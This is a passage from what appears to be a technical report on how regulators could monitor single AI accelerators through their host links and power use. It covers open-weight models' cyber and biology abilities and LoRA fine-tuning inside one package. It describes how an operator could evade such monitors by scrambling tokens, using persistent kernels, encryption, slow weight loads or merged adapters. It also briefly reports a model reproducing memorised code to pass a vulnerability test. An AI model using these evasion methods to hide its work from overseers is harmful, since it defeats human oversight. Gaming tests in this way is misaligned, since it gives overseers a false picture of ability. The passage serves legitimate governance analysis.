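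The models were small image classifiers, and the newest card tested was an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018. The attack took extensive reverse engineering because Nvidia doesn't publish the format of its commands, but a regulator with Nvidia's cooperation wouldn't have to do that work. A monitor for a large language model would have to handle thousands of times more data and keep up with new hardware and drivers.

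A regulator could tell from the kernels what kind of work the accelerator is doing. Training, for example, needs kernels that calculate gradients and update weights, which ordinary inference doesn't use. A software library may contain kernels for both, so the monitor would have to check which ones the CPU starts. With a CUDA graph, the monitor would have to inspect the recorded sequence when the CPU sets it up.

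An operator who writes custom kernels can make this much harder. A single persistent kernel could contain the code for several kinds of work and switch between them inside the package. The monitor would record only that the kernel had started, and would have to work out from its code everything it might do. Petrie and Aarne add that monitoring kernels is useful only if the accelerator can be trusted to execute them as sent. One approach they discuss is to let developers use the hardware only through a software framework with a limited set of functions. The monitor could then check that the code was approved, which is far easier than analysing unfamiliar code.

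The prompts and replies are easier to read than the kernels. Anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn token numbers back into text, and 1 GB a day is easy to store. A monitor on an unencrypted link in an ordinary server could therefore record every conversation in full.

Few operators or users would accept a monitor that reads their text. A guarantee processor could keep the text private, but it would still need a way to judge whether a conversation broke the rules. An operator could also disguise the text by having the CPU scramble the token numbers and a kernel unscramble them inside the package. With only 12 KB of output a second, this would take a negligible share of the accelerator's time. The monitor could detect this only by finding the unscrambling code or noticing that the tokens made no sense.

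### When the CPU does more of the work

The 12 KB/s figure assumes that the accelerator picks each token itself, using scores it calculates for every entry in the vocabulary. With 128,000 entries and 2 bytes per score, the scores for one token take up 256 KB, 64,000 times as much as the token's number. If the CPU picked the tokens instead, the accelerator would have to send it 3,000 sets of scores every second, or about 770 MB/s.

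Serving software can avoid this by choosing tokens on the accelerator. *FlashSampling* (2026) cites a measurement in which choosing tokens still took over 10% of the generation time on a single GPU. It describes a method in which the accelerator calculates the scores for one part of the vocabulary at a time and keeps a single candidate from each part, so it doesn't write the full list of scores even to HBM. Here too, the faster design gives a link monitor less to record.

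The links carry much more traffic when part of the model doesn't fit in the package. If the same 16-bit model ran on an H100, which has 80 GB of memory, at least 60 GB of weights would have to stay in the server's main memory, and the accelerator would have to fetch them again for every step. At 64 GB/s, each fetch would take almost a second, so the model would slow from 30 steps a second to about one, and the link would always be full. A monitor could easily recognise the same 60 GB arriving repeatedly.

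The KV cache can also leave the package. When a user pauses, the software may move that conversation's cache to the server's memory to make room for another user's. In the example, if each conversation's cache left and returned once a minute, the traffic would average about 550 MB/s in each direction.

The size of the cache depends on the model's design. According to *PipeAxes* (2026), it takes 256 KiB per token for the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, 144 KiB for the one with 8 billion and 96 KiB for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3 30B-A3B. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the cache for a prompt of 32,768 tokens is about 8.6 GB, which would cross the host link in 0.13 seconds. A monitor that could match the size of such a transfer with the length of the conversation would have a clue to which model was running, even if it had missed the weight load.

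| Arrangement | Traffic on the host link in the example |
|---|---|
| All data in HBM, accelerator chooses tokens | 12 KB/s out |
| CPU chooses tokens from the full scores | 770 MB/s out |
| Each cache leaves and returns once a minute | about 550 MB/s each way |
| 60 GB of weights in the server's memory (H100) | up to 64 GB/s in, about one step a second |

Large services sometimes process prompts on one group of accelerators, generate replies on another, and send the cache between them. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) measured the effect of this using vLLM on eight AMD MI300X accelerators, four for each stage. The transfers reduced throughput by an average factor of 1.4 and made users wait 1.9 times as long for the first token. An operator with one accelerator runs both stages in the same package and sends none of this data.

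### Encrypted host links

So far, we have assumed that the monitor can read the traffic, but confidential computing can prevent this. These hardware features let customers use someone else's server without its owner being able to read their data. With an Nvidia accelerator, the customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine on the CPU. That virtual machine and the accelerator encrypt the data they exchange over PCIe. Nvidia designed the system to withstand people who tap the link, as a link monitor does.

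When the accelerator starts, the driver inside the virtual machine and a processor inside the accelerator agree on a master secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that an H100 and its driver derive from this secret, for different purposes and directions. Neither the cloud company that owns the server nor a monitor on the link has any of these keys.

Without the keys, a monitor can't read the weights, kernels, prompts or replies, but it can still measure their size and timing. The encryption method, AES-GCM, produces output of the same length as its input, plus a short tag for detecting changes. A load of 140 GB therefore still looks like about 140 GB, though encryption makes it slower. Asad and Grunseid give two speeds for encrypted copies to a B200, about 10 GB/s and 3.5 GB/s. At those speeds, the load would take 14 or 40 seconds.

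Encryption also gives operators a strong reason to send fewer commands, because it adds about 12 microseconds to each submission. It lengthened a step of the 181-kernel test program from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds without a graph, but only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds with a full graph. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, conclude that full graphs are essential for confidential serving. An operator who follows this advice hides the content of the commands and removes most of the commands a monitor could have counted.

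Some information leaks despite the encryption. Gu and colleagues examined the buffers in the server's memory through which an H100 and its driver exchange encrypted messages. The message headers were readable, and one header field could reveal the type of some requests with high accuracy. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so their timing revealed something about their size. The driver also signed its commands for wiping freed memory but didn't encrypt them, so an observer could tell when an operator had freed a large amount of memory, perhaps because a model had finished its work.

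The team looked at these buffers from the server's side and didn't tap the PCIe link. But the accelerator exchanges data with the same buffers over the link, so a link monitor could probably see much of the same information. The largest uncertainty is about CUDA traffic, which includes the weights, the kernels and the commands to start them. Nvidia keeps this part of its software closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how it protects the data. They reported their findings to Nvidia, which could close some of the gaps.

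Older attacks show how much timing and size can reveal, but they also tapped the wires between the GPU and its memory. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) used PCIe traffic to find out when kernels started and finished and how much data the CPU copied. It combined this with the addresses and timing of every memory access, recorded on the memory wires. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes an attack on both PCIe and the memory wires that works on encrypted data because it uses only the addresses. In a data-centre accelerator, the memory wires are inside the package, so a link monitor would see only the PCIe traffic.

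The monitor could read the traffic again if it had the keys. The operator could hand over the master secret, or Nvidia could change its firmware so that the guarantee processor takes part in the key exchange. An operator who supplied a false key would probably be caught at once, because the tags on the encrypted data wouldn't match. The keys remove only the link's own encryption, though, so if the operator had also scrambled the prompts in software, they would still be scrambled after the monitor decrypted the traffic.

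Reading HBM directly isn't an easy way around the problem for a guarantee processor, either. Nvidia supports such reads by other devices, but Petrie and Aarne point out that its confidential computing blocked them, at least in the version available in early 2025. A regulator who wanted more than sizes and timings would therefore need the operator to share the encryption keys or turn off confidential computing. Customers with legitimate secrets could reasonably object to both.

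### What the weight load can establish

The weight load is the hardest part of the trace to remove. An operator can replace thousands of commands with one and disguise a few kilobytes of text, but an existing model still has to enter the package, and a large one takes up many gigabytes.

The amount of data sent when the weights are loaded gives a rough idea of how many parameters the model has. A load of 140 GB could be 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, 140 billion at 8 bits or 280 billion at 4 bits (about 260 billion if the load includes the scales that 4-bit formats use). A monitor can tell these apart by the number format if it can read the data, but not if it sees only encrypted traffic. Operators can make a model look larger by adding meaningless data, but making it look smaller is much harder because trained weights don't compress very far without losing accuracy.

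They could also load the model slowly to avoid an obvious burst. At 1 MB/s, a 140 GB model would take about 39 hours to load, and the transfer would be easy to mistake for other traffic. A monitor that kept a running total of incoming data would still detect that the accelerator had received enough data for a large model, but the total might not show whether the data was a model.

The time of the load shows the earliest the model could have started running, but not how long it ran. The weights stay in HBM until the operator overwrites them or cuts the power, so a single load could be followed by an hour of use or six months of it. Only later traffic, such as commands and output tokens, can show which.

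A monitor that can read the weights may be able to identify a public model. The simplest method is to calculate a short digital fingerprint of the incoming data and look it up in a list of fingerprints from published models. This fails if even one weight has changed, and serving software often converts or rearranges weights before loading them. The monitor could instead compare samples of the weights themselves, which would still match closely after rounding or small alterations. Zhu and colleagues recovered complete weights from PCIe traffic, so the data needed for both methods does cross an unencrypted link. Encryption, by the link or by the operator's own software, would defeat both methods.

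An identification would also apply only to the model as it was loaded. The operator could later fine-tune the model inside the package, and the changed weights wouldn't have to cross the link unless someone wanted a copy outside the package.

Even identifying the model perfectly doesn't reveal what people ask it to do. A hospital summarising patients' notes and a gang writing fraudulent emails could load the same 140 GB in the same two seconds. But by identifying the model, the monitor can establish the limit of what users can do with it until someone modifies it or connects it to other tools.

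## What open-weight models on one accelerator can do

A regulator who knows which model an accelerator is running still has to judge how dangerous that model is. Published tests mostly compare models by release date and rarely by whether one accelerator could run them. The memory limits worked out earlier narrow these results to those that apply to a single package.

### The lag behind the frontier

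In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for the abilities of the best AI models to become available on a single gaming card. It fitted one straight line to the scores over time of the best open-weight models small enough for such a card at 4 bits, and another to those of the best models of any size. The lag is the average distance between the two lines, in months.

Epoch measured the lag in four ways. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks, including those two, so it isn't independent evidence. LM Arena rates models by which of two answers users prefer. The lag was 6.3 months on the index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena. EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. In December 2024, o1,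 then OpenAI's most advanced model, had scored 75%.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The bigger gap on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, fits this explanation, although LM Arena ratings have problems too. Small models were also catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

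A data-centre accelerator has several times the memory of a gaming card, so the open-weight models it can run should trail the leading models by less time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of the gap. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which fits in an H200 at 4 bits, scores 145.8. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models four months earlier, scores 145.1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which fits in an H100, scores 140.8, between two OpenAI models released 8 and 11 months before it. These scores are uncertain by several points, and rounding Qwen3 to 4 bits might lower its score.

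Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models, regardless of size, lagged closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. This test is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resampled datasets. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't tune for, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Both would make the true gap larger.

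Later estimates of the gap mostly fall between four and seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, and judged its overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September and six to seven months on cyber tasks in October.

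All these tests may miss part of what a model can do. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that CAISI and Epoch test models with simple, standard tools, but people use models inside more elaborate agent programs, which let a model run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Developers train models to work in such programs, so a simple test might understate some models' abilities more than others'.

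### Cyber attacks

The clearest evidence of danger comes from computer security. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

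AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest would normally require someone with over ten years of experience. The models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

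The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability when Anthropic released it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks have none of the staff or software that a well-defended company would use to stop an attack.

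GLM-5.2 is too large for most accelerators but fits in the largest package now shipping, AMD's MI455X. *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash* (Laurent, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, uses the same base model and has 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the weights take about 402 GB, which is too much for any 288 GB accelerator but leaves 30 GB free in the MI455X. AISI doesn't give a size for V4-Pro, so the V4-Pro results can't be tied to a particular package.

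Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and it was much better at building exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted access to in the spring because it could build sophisticated exploits on its own. Part of the comparison used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages (The Decoder). Kumari reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance.

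Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Zhipu. But they report that CAISI, which has no such commercial interest, found Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model whose results are more relevant to a single accelerator. The researchers gave it public information about two known flaws in Chrome, and it combined the flaws into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. The model has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at 4 bits per parameter it needs about 173 GB and fits in a B200. At 8 bits it would need an MI455X.

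| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest package that holds them | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 402 GB | 432 GB | 4 to 7 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.3 | 402 GB | 432 GB | 50 complete Chrome exploits in 410 attempts |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 173 GB | 192 GB | one exploit built from two known flaws |

The Flash result is a single success that used flaws other people had already found, and a human guided the work. Finding new flaws is harder, but the full GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

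Some of its other successes probably came more from memory than from skill. The security company Irregular hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reproduced code from memory, which could have helped it spot what the testers had changed. Such recall would not help with a company's private software. In a separate test of 13 simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and never completed the other ten, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

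### Biology

The evidence for biology is weaker and mixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But good written advice doesn't necessarily enable an untrained person to do the work.

Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomized trial published in February 2026. The 153 participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks either with or without help from AI models. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

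These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Its results do make it unlikely that the models of the time could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. The trial wasn't designed to show how much the models could help someone with training, who might need help with only one difficult step.

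The trial used models from mid-2025. Given the lags Epoch measured, models of roughly that ability would have fit in one package by sometime in the first half of 2026. The result is therefore moderately reassuring about those models, but less so about later ones. GLM-5.2 fits in an MI455X and is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out months after the trial's models. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, so the four-to-seven-month gap may not hold for biology.

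### Persuasion and fraud

A model's size seems to matter less for persuasion. In AISI experiments published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models, including open-weight ones small enough for a single accelerator, discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. The instructions a model received and any extra training in persuasion made more difference than its size, and better instructions need no extra hardware.

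For fraud, the amount of text matters as well as its quality. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example generates 3,000 tokens a second on one accelerator, enough for about 860,000 emails of 300 tokens each per day. It could also hold 100 short conversations at once, and probably more, since people take time to reply. Models that fit in an H100 can very likely write a convincing email, which is a much easier task than writing a browser exploit.

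This shows how much text one accelerator can produce, but it doesn't measure how many people would fall for it. Fraudsters also need addresses, mail servers that filters don't block, and bank accounts to receive the money. They would probably run short of these long before text, so a second accelerator might not help them much.

### What the hardware limits

Answer quality depends on the weights and the number format, not on how many accelerators the operator has. GLM-5.3-Flash on one rented B200 should answer as well as it does in Zhipu's own data centre if the number format is the same. A 4-bit copy may do somewhat worse than the versions in the tests above, which could have run at a higher precision.

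These models can run faster than their size suggests. GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token, or about 22 GB at 4 bits. An MI455X can read that much from its memory in about a millisecond, so the upper limit for one user is around 1,000 tokens a second. Even a tenth of that would be faster than most people read.

An operator with one accelerator has limited memory for the KV cache. GLM-5.3-Flash at 4 bits leaves about 113 GB for it in a 288 GB package. If the model needed as much cache per token as Llama 3 70B, this would hold about 340,000 tokens, enough for three agents that each have a little over 100,000 tokens of code, commands and results in context. Under the same assumption, a B200 would hold only about 50,000 tokens. Many newer models need less cache per token, so these figures may be too low.

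The Chrome exploit shows that such a budget can be enough. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* calculates that $20.40 would pay for between 100 and 300 million tokens. Most of those tokens were probably input, because an agent program usually resends the whole conversation at each step. On a private accelerator, the software can keep the conversation in the KV cache and avoid most of the repeated work.

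Fewer accelerators also mean fewer attempts in a given time, which matters a lot when most attempts fail. GLM-5.3 succeeded on ExploitBench about once in eight attempts. If each attempt took eight hours, as the Flash exploit did, eight attempts would take almost three days on one accelerator but only eight hours on eight. The real figure could be quite different, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others and the benchmark's attempts may not take eight hours. Still, an attacker can make up for a shortage of hardware by taking more time, because, unlike with fraud or persuasion, they can tell immediately whether an exploit works.

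### A ceiling or a delay

A regulator could accept a blind spot for single accelerators if the models that fit in them always remained too weak to cause serious harm. Some evidence supports the view that they will. Open models still trail closed ones, and Epoch's estimate of the overall gap rose slightly from three months. Strong cyber abilities are also far from universal among open models. On an Anthropic test in which a model must take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, but Tom's Hardware reports that two other prominent open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

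Tom's Hardware says that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed with its safeguards removed would take an enormous amount of computing power. That is true for someone with a gaming card, but less convincing for anyone who can rent an MI455X, and even less convincing when applied to the Flash model.

An open-weight model that lags behind today's frontier can still pass a fixed level of ability that the frontier passed some months ago. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any new capability at the frontier will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. GLM-5.3 took about four months to match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

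A limit on memory wouldn't necessarily have slowed this progress. GLM-5.2 failed all the program-control tasks on which GLM-5.3 scored 4% two months later. Both models have the same base and number of parameters, and Zhipu made the improvement entirely through further training, so the newer model needs no more memory for its weights. The largest accelerator packages also keep growing, so both training and hardware are increasing what a single accelerator can do.

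The value of the delay depends on how much defenders can do with it, which in computer security is a lot. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became public. By the time an attacker gets the same ability four months later, defenders may have repaired the best targets.

Security fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders would have to deliver fixes faster to benefit fully from a head start.

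A delay of a few months probably helps defenders less in biology than in software. Software companies can patch millions of machines in a day, but vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take much longer, and a laboratory method that works now will still work next year. If a frontier model ever gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon, a model on one accelerator could probably offer similar help before those defences were ready.

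## Low-rank fine-tuning on one accelerator

Full training of a 70-billion-parameter model needs several linked accelerators, and a link monitor could detect the traffic between them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning, needs only slightly more memory than running the model, so it can change the same model inside a single accelerator.

### Small matrices beside frozen weights

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), a team at Microsoft, introduced the method in *LoRA*. A weight matrix W turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers, so it has d_in × d_out entries. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. With LoRA, W stays frozen and the model uses

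W + BA

in its place. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, so their product is the same size as W. The number r, called the rank, is small, often between 8 and 64. Training changes only A and B, which have r(d_in + d_out) entries between them.

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has about 67 million entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 entries, or 0.4% as many.

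The rank limits what the addition can do. A computes 16 combinations of the input numbers, and B sets how strongly each combination affects each output number. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task takes only a few such adjustments, because the model already has most of the skills it needs.

B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. The trained matrices for the whole model form an adapter. An operator can store the adapter separately and swap it for another, or add BA to W permanently. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original.

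### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

Llama 3 70B has seven large weight matrices in each of its 80 layers. Rank-16 adapters for all of them contain about 0.2 billion parameters. Only these parameters need gradients and optimizer state, so at the usual 16 bytes each, the training state takes about 3.3 GB. The frozen weights take 140 GB at 16 bits each.

Operators can also shrink the frozen weights. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores them at 4 bits and expands each layer's weights to 16 bits when that layer's multiplication runs. Frozen weights never change, so they don't need the 32-bit master copy that full training keeps.

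QLoRA's 4-bit format places more of its 16 values near zero, where most weights lie. Every 64 weights share a scale, which would add half a bit per weight if stored at 32 bits. Rounding the scales as well reduces this to about 0.13 bits and saves about 3 GB on a 70-billion-parameter model.

| | Full training | LoRA, 16-bit weights | LoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training state | 1,120 GB | 143 GB | 39 GB |
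| Smallest package with room for it | none | 192 GB | 80 GB |

These totals exclude activations. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a single piece of text, Dettmers and colleagues measured 567 MB of gradients for the layer inputs, over 20 times the size of the adapter. Recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them cut this to 18 MB.

Measurements support the estimates. *FinLoRA* (2024) reports about 43 GB for fine-tuning Llama 3 70B at 4 bits with rank-8 adapters, which leaves almost half of an H100's memory free. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 145 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits with rank 16. At 2 bits, a gaming card is enough, at least for short texts. *ModuLoRA* (2023) reports 21.8 GB for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on texts of up to 128 tokens.

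Rounding the frozen weights seems to have little effect on accuracy. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, *AQLoRA* (2026) found the same score, 89.0, for a mostly 4-bit version and for ordinary 16-bit LoRA. Peak memory was 10.6 GiB for the mostly 4-bit version and 19.1 GiB for ordinary LoRA. Each was run only once, so the tests could have missed a small difference in accuracy.

Mixture-of-experts models can need much larger adapters, because every expert has its own matrices. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained about 2.6 billion parameters to adapt all the experts of Qwen3 30B-A3B at rank 64. At 16 bytes each, that is 42 GB of training state, more than twice the size of the model's weights at 4 bits. Lowering the experts' rank reduces this proportionally, but a model that barely fits in the accelerator when running, such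 as GLM-5.3 with 30 GB to spare in an MI455X, might still not leave enough room for fine-tuning.

### What a run sends over the links

Suppose an operator fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of text, about as much as 75 novels.

| Data | Direction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | in | 140 GB at 16 bits, about 36 GB at 4 bits |
| Training text | in | 40 MB |
| Adapter | out | 0.4 GB, or nothing |

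The CPU also sends commands to start the kernels, as it does in inference, and the operator will probably want an occasional number showing how training is going.

The weight load is the same as for inference, so a monitor can't tell from it that training will follow. Its size depends on where the software converts the weights to 4-bit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, notes that the usual 4-bit conversion of Qwen3 30B-A3B starts from the 16-bit weights at loading time. The full 16-bit weights cross the host link if the accelerator does the conversion, but only the 4-bit weights cross if the CPU does it.

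The 40 MB of text could all cross PCIe at the beginning, in under a millisecond. The same model serving 100 conversations sends out about that much text in an hour.

The adapter is easier to notice. At 2 bytes per number it takes up about 0.4 GB, as much as those 100 conversations would produce in nearly ten hours. A monitor that measured only sizes could flag it leaving the accelerator. But the operator could send it slowly, or use rank 1, which shrinks the adapter to about 26 MB. An operator who plans to use the model on the same accelerator can merge the adapter into the weights and send nothing. A power cut would then erase the fine-tuning, but repeating it takes little time.

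QLoRA adds traffic if the accelerator runs out of memory on an unusually long text, because the software then moves optimizer state to the server's memory and fetches it again for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues needed this feature to fit a 33-billion-parameter model into 24 GB and a 65-billion-parameter model into 48 GB, and they report that these transfers were rare. An H100 has enough spare memory to avoid them.

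A monitor that can read the link could recognise the training kernels, and the text sent over it might show what the operator was training the model to do. Encryption would hide both. Power readings can still separate training from inference, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found on an H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. However, LoRA leaves a shorter trace than full fine-tuning.

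### How long it takes

Full training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Two calculate the model's prediction, two carry the error back through the layers to calculate how each layer's output should have differed, and two calculate the gradient for every weight. LoRA skips nearly all of the weight-gradient calculation because the frozen weights don't need gradients.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article the AI company published in September 2025, works this out for a square matrix with N rows and columns. One token takes 3N² multiply-and-add operations in full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr in LoRA. With N = 8,192 and r = 16, LoRA takes 67% as many. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses the same count for a whole model: four FLOP per parameter and six per adapter parameter. In the example the adapter adds less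 than half a percent, so it can be left out:

4 × 70 billion × 10 million = 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second, this takes about 47 minutes. That speed is reasonable for a new accelerator, since Rubin is rated at four times as much with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵, and software rarely achieves much more than half of the rated speed, so the run would take an hour and a half or longer. Recalculating activations to save memory would lengthen the run by up to 50%.

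Dettmers and colleagues took 24 hours to fine-tune their 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB GPU in 2023. A regulator who checks an accelerator once a day could have caught that run in progress, but would probably miss one that lasts an hour.

### When an adapter is as good as full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed as well as or better than full fine-tuning on the models they tested, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This gives a regulator more reason to worry about LoRA than if it only worked for minor adjustments. Later comparisons have been more mixed, mostly because the amount of new material the model had to learn varied.

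In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on code and mathematics. In one set of experiments, they trained it on raw text, as in its original training, for up to 20 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning on code raised its success rate on a set of programming problems to 26.3%. The best adapter, at rank 256, reached 22.4% after 20 billion tokens, roughly what full fine-tuning had achieved after 4 billion. The gap was wider on mathematics, where full fine-tuning reached 29.3% and the adapter 20.3%.

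The adapters did much better when the training material was questions with answers. On about 73 million tokens of programming exercises, repeated several times, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning at nearly 50%, while a rank-16 adapter reached about 36%. LoRA also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After training on the programming exercises, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41% on three tests of general knowledge and common sense, and the model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 51%.

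Thinking Machines offers an explanation based on capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter and that memorising typical text takes roughly 1 bit per token. The rank-256 adapters had about 640 million parameters, enough to store 1.3 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens contain around 20 billion bits. The adapter in the 70-billion-parameter example can store about 0.4 billion bits, 40 times as many as its 10 million tokens contain. The estimate is rough because a model can learn something useful from a text without memorising it.

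Below this limit, Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning if every layer had an adapter. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which turned out to work less well. LoRA's results also worsened more than full fine-tuning's when each training step used a very large batch of text, but both methods did best with small batches.

Newer measurements suggest that LoRA still trails full fine-tuning slightly. O'Neill and colleagues at the AI infrastructure company Baseten compared the methods on four customer tasks, using models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning predicted held-out text at least as well in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement. Results were also close for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a stricter comparison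 from 2022, which used separate data to choose and to score the models. In that comparison, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

Few operators would rent several more accelerators to gain a point or two. LoRA's weakness matters mainly to someone teaching a model a large new field, and a single accelerator is slow at that. Even with LoRA, training the 70-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens would take 65 days at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

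### Reinforcement learning with adapters

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. It attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use this method heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1, and attributes this to how little information the adapter has to store. An attempt may contain thousands of tokens, but its score provides only about one bit of information, indicating whether the attempt worked. In one experiment, 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems yielded at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters.

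In an extreme case, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions produced 83%. The improvement to 91% may be smaller than it appears, because the paper also lists another score for the untrained model, 88%. On harder problems, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

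So few numbers can hardly contain any mathematics. They more likely bring out skills the model learned in its original training, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models had seen similar problems there. A link monitor therefore can't use a minimum size to tell a trained adapter from a harmless outgoing message, and an operator could even copy a 26-byte adapter from a screen by hand.

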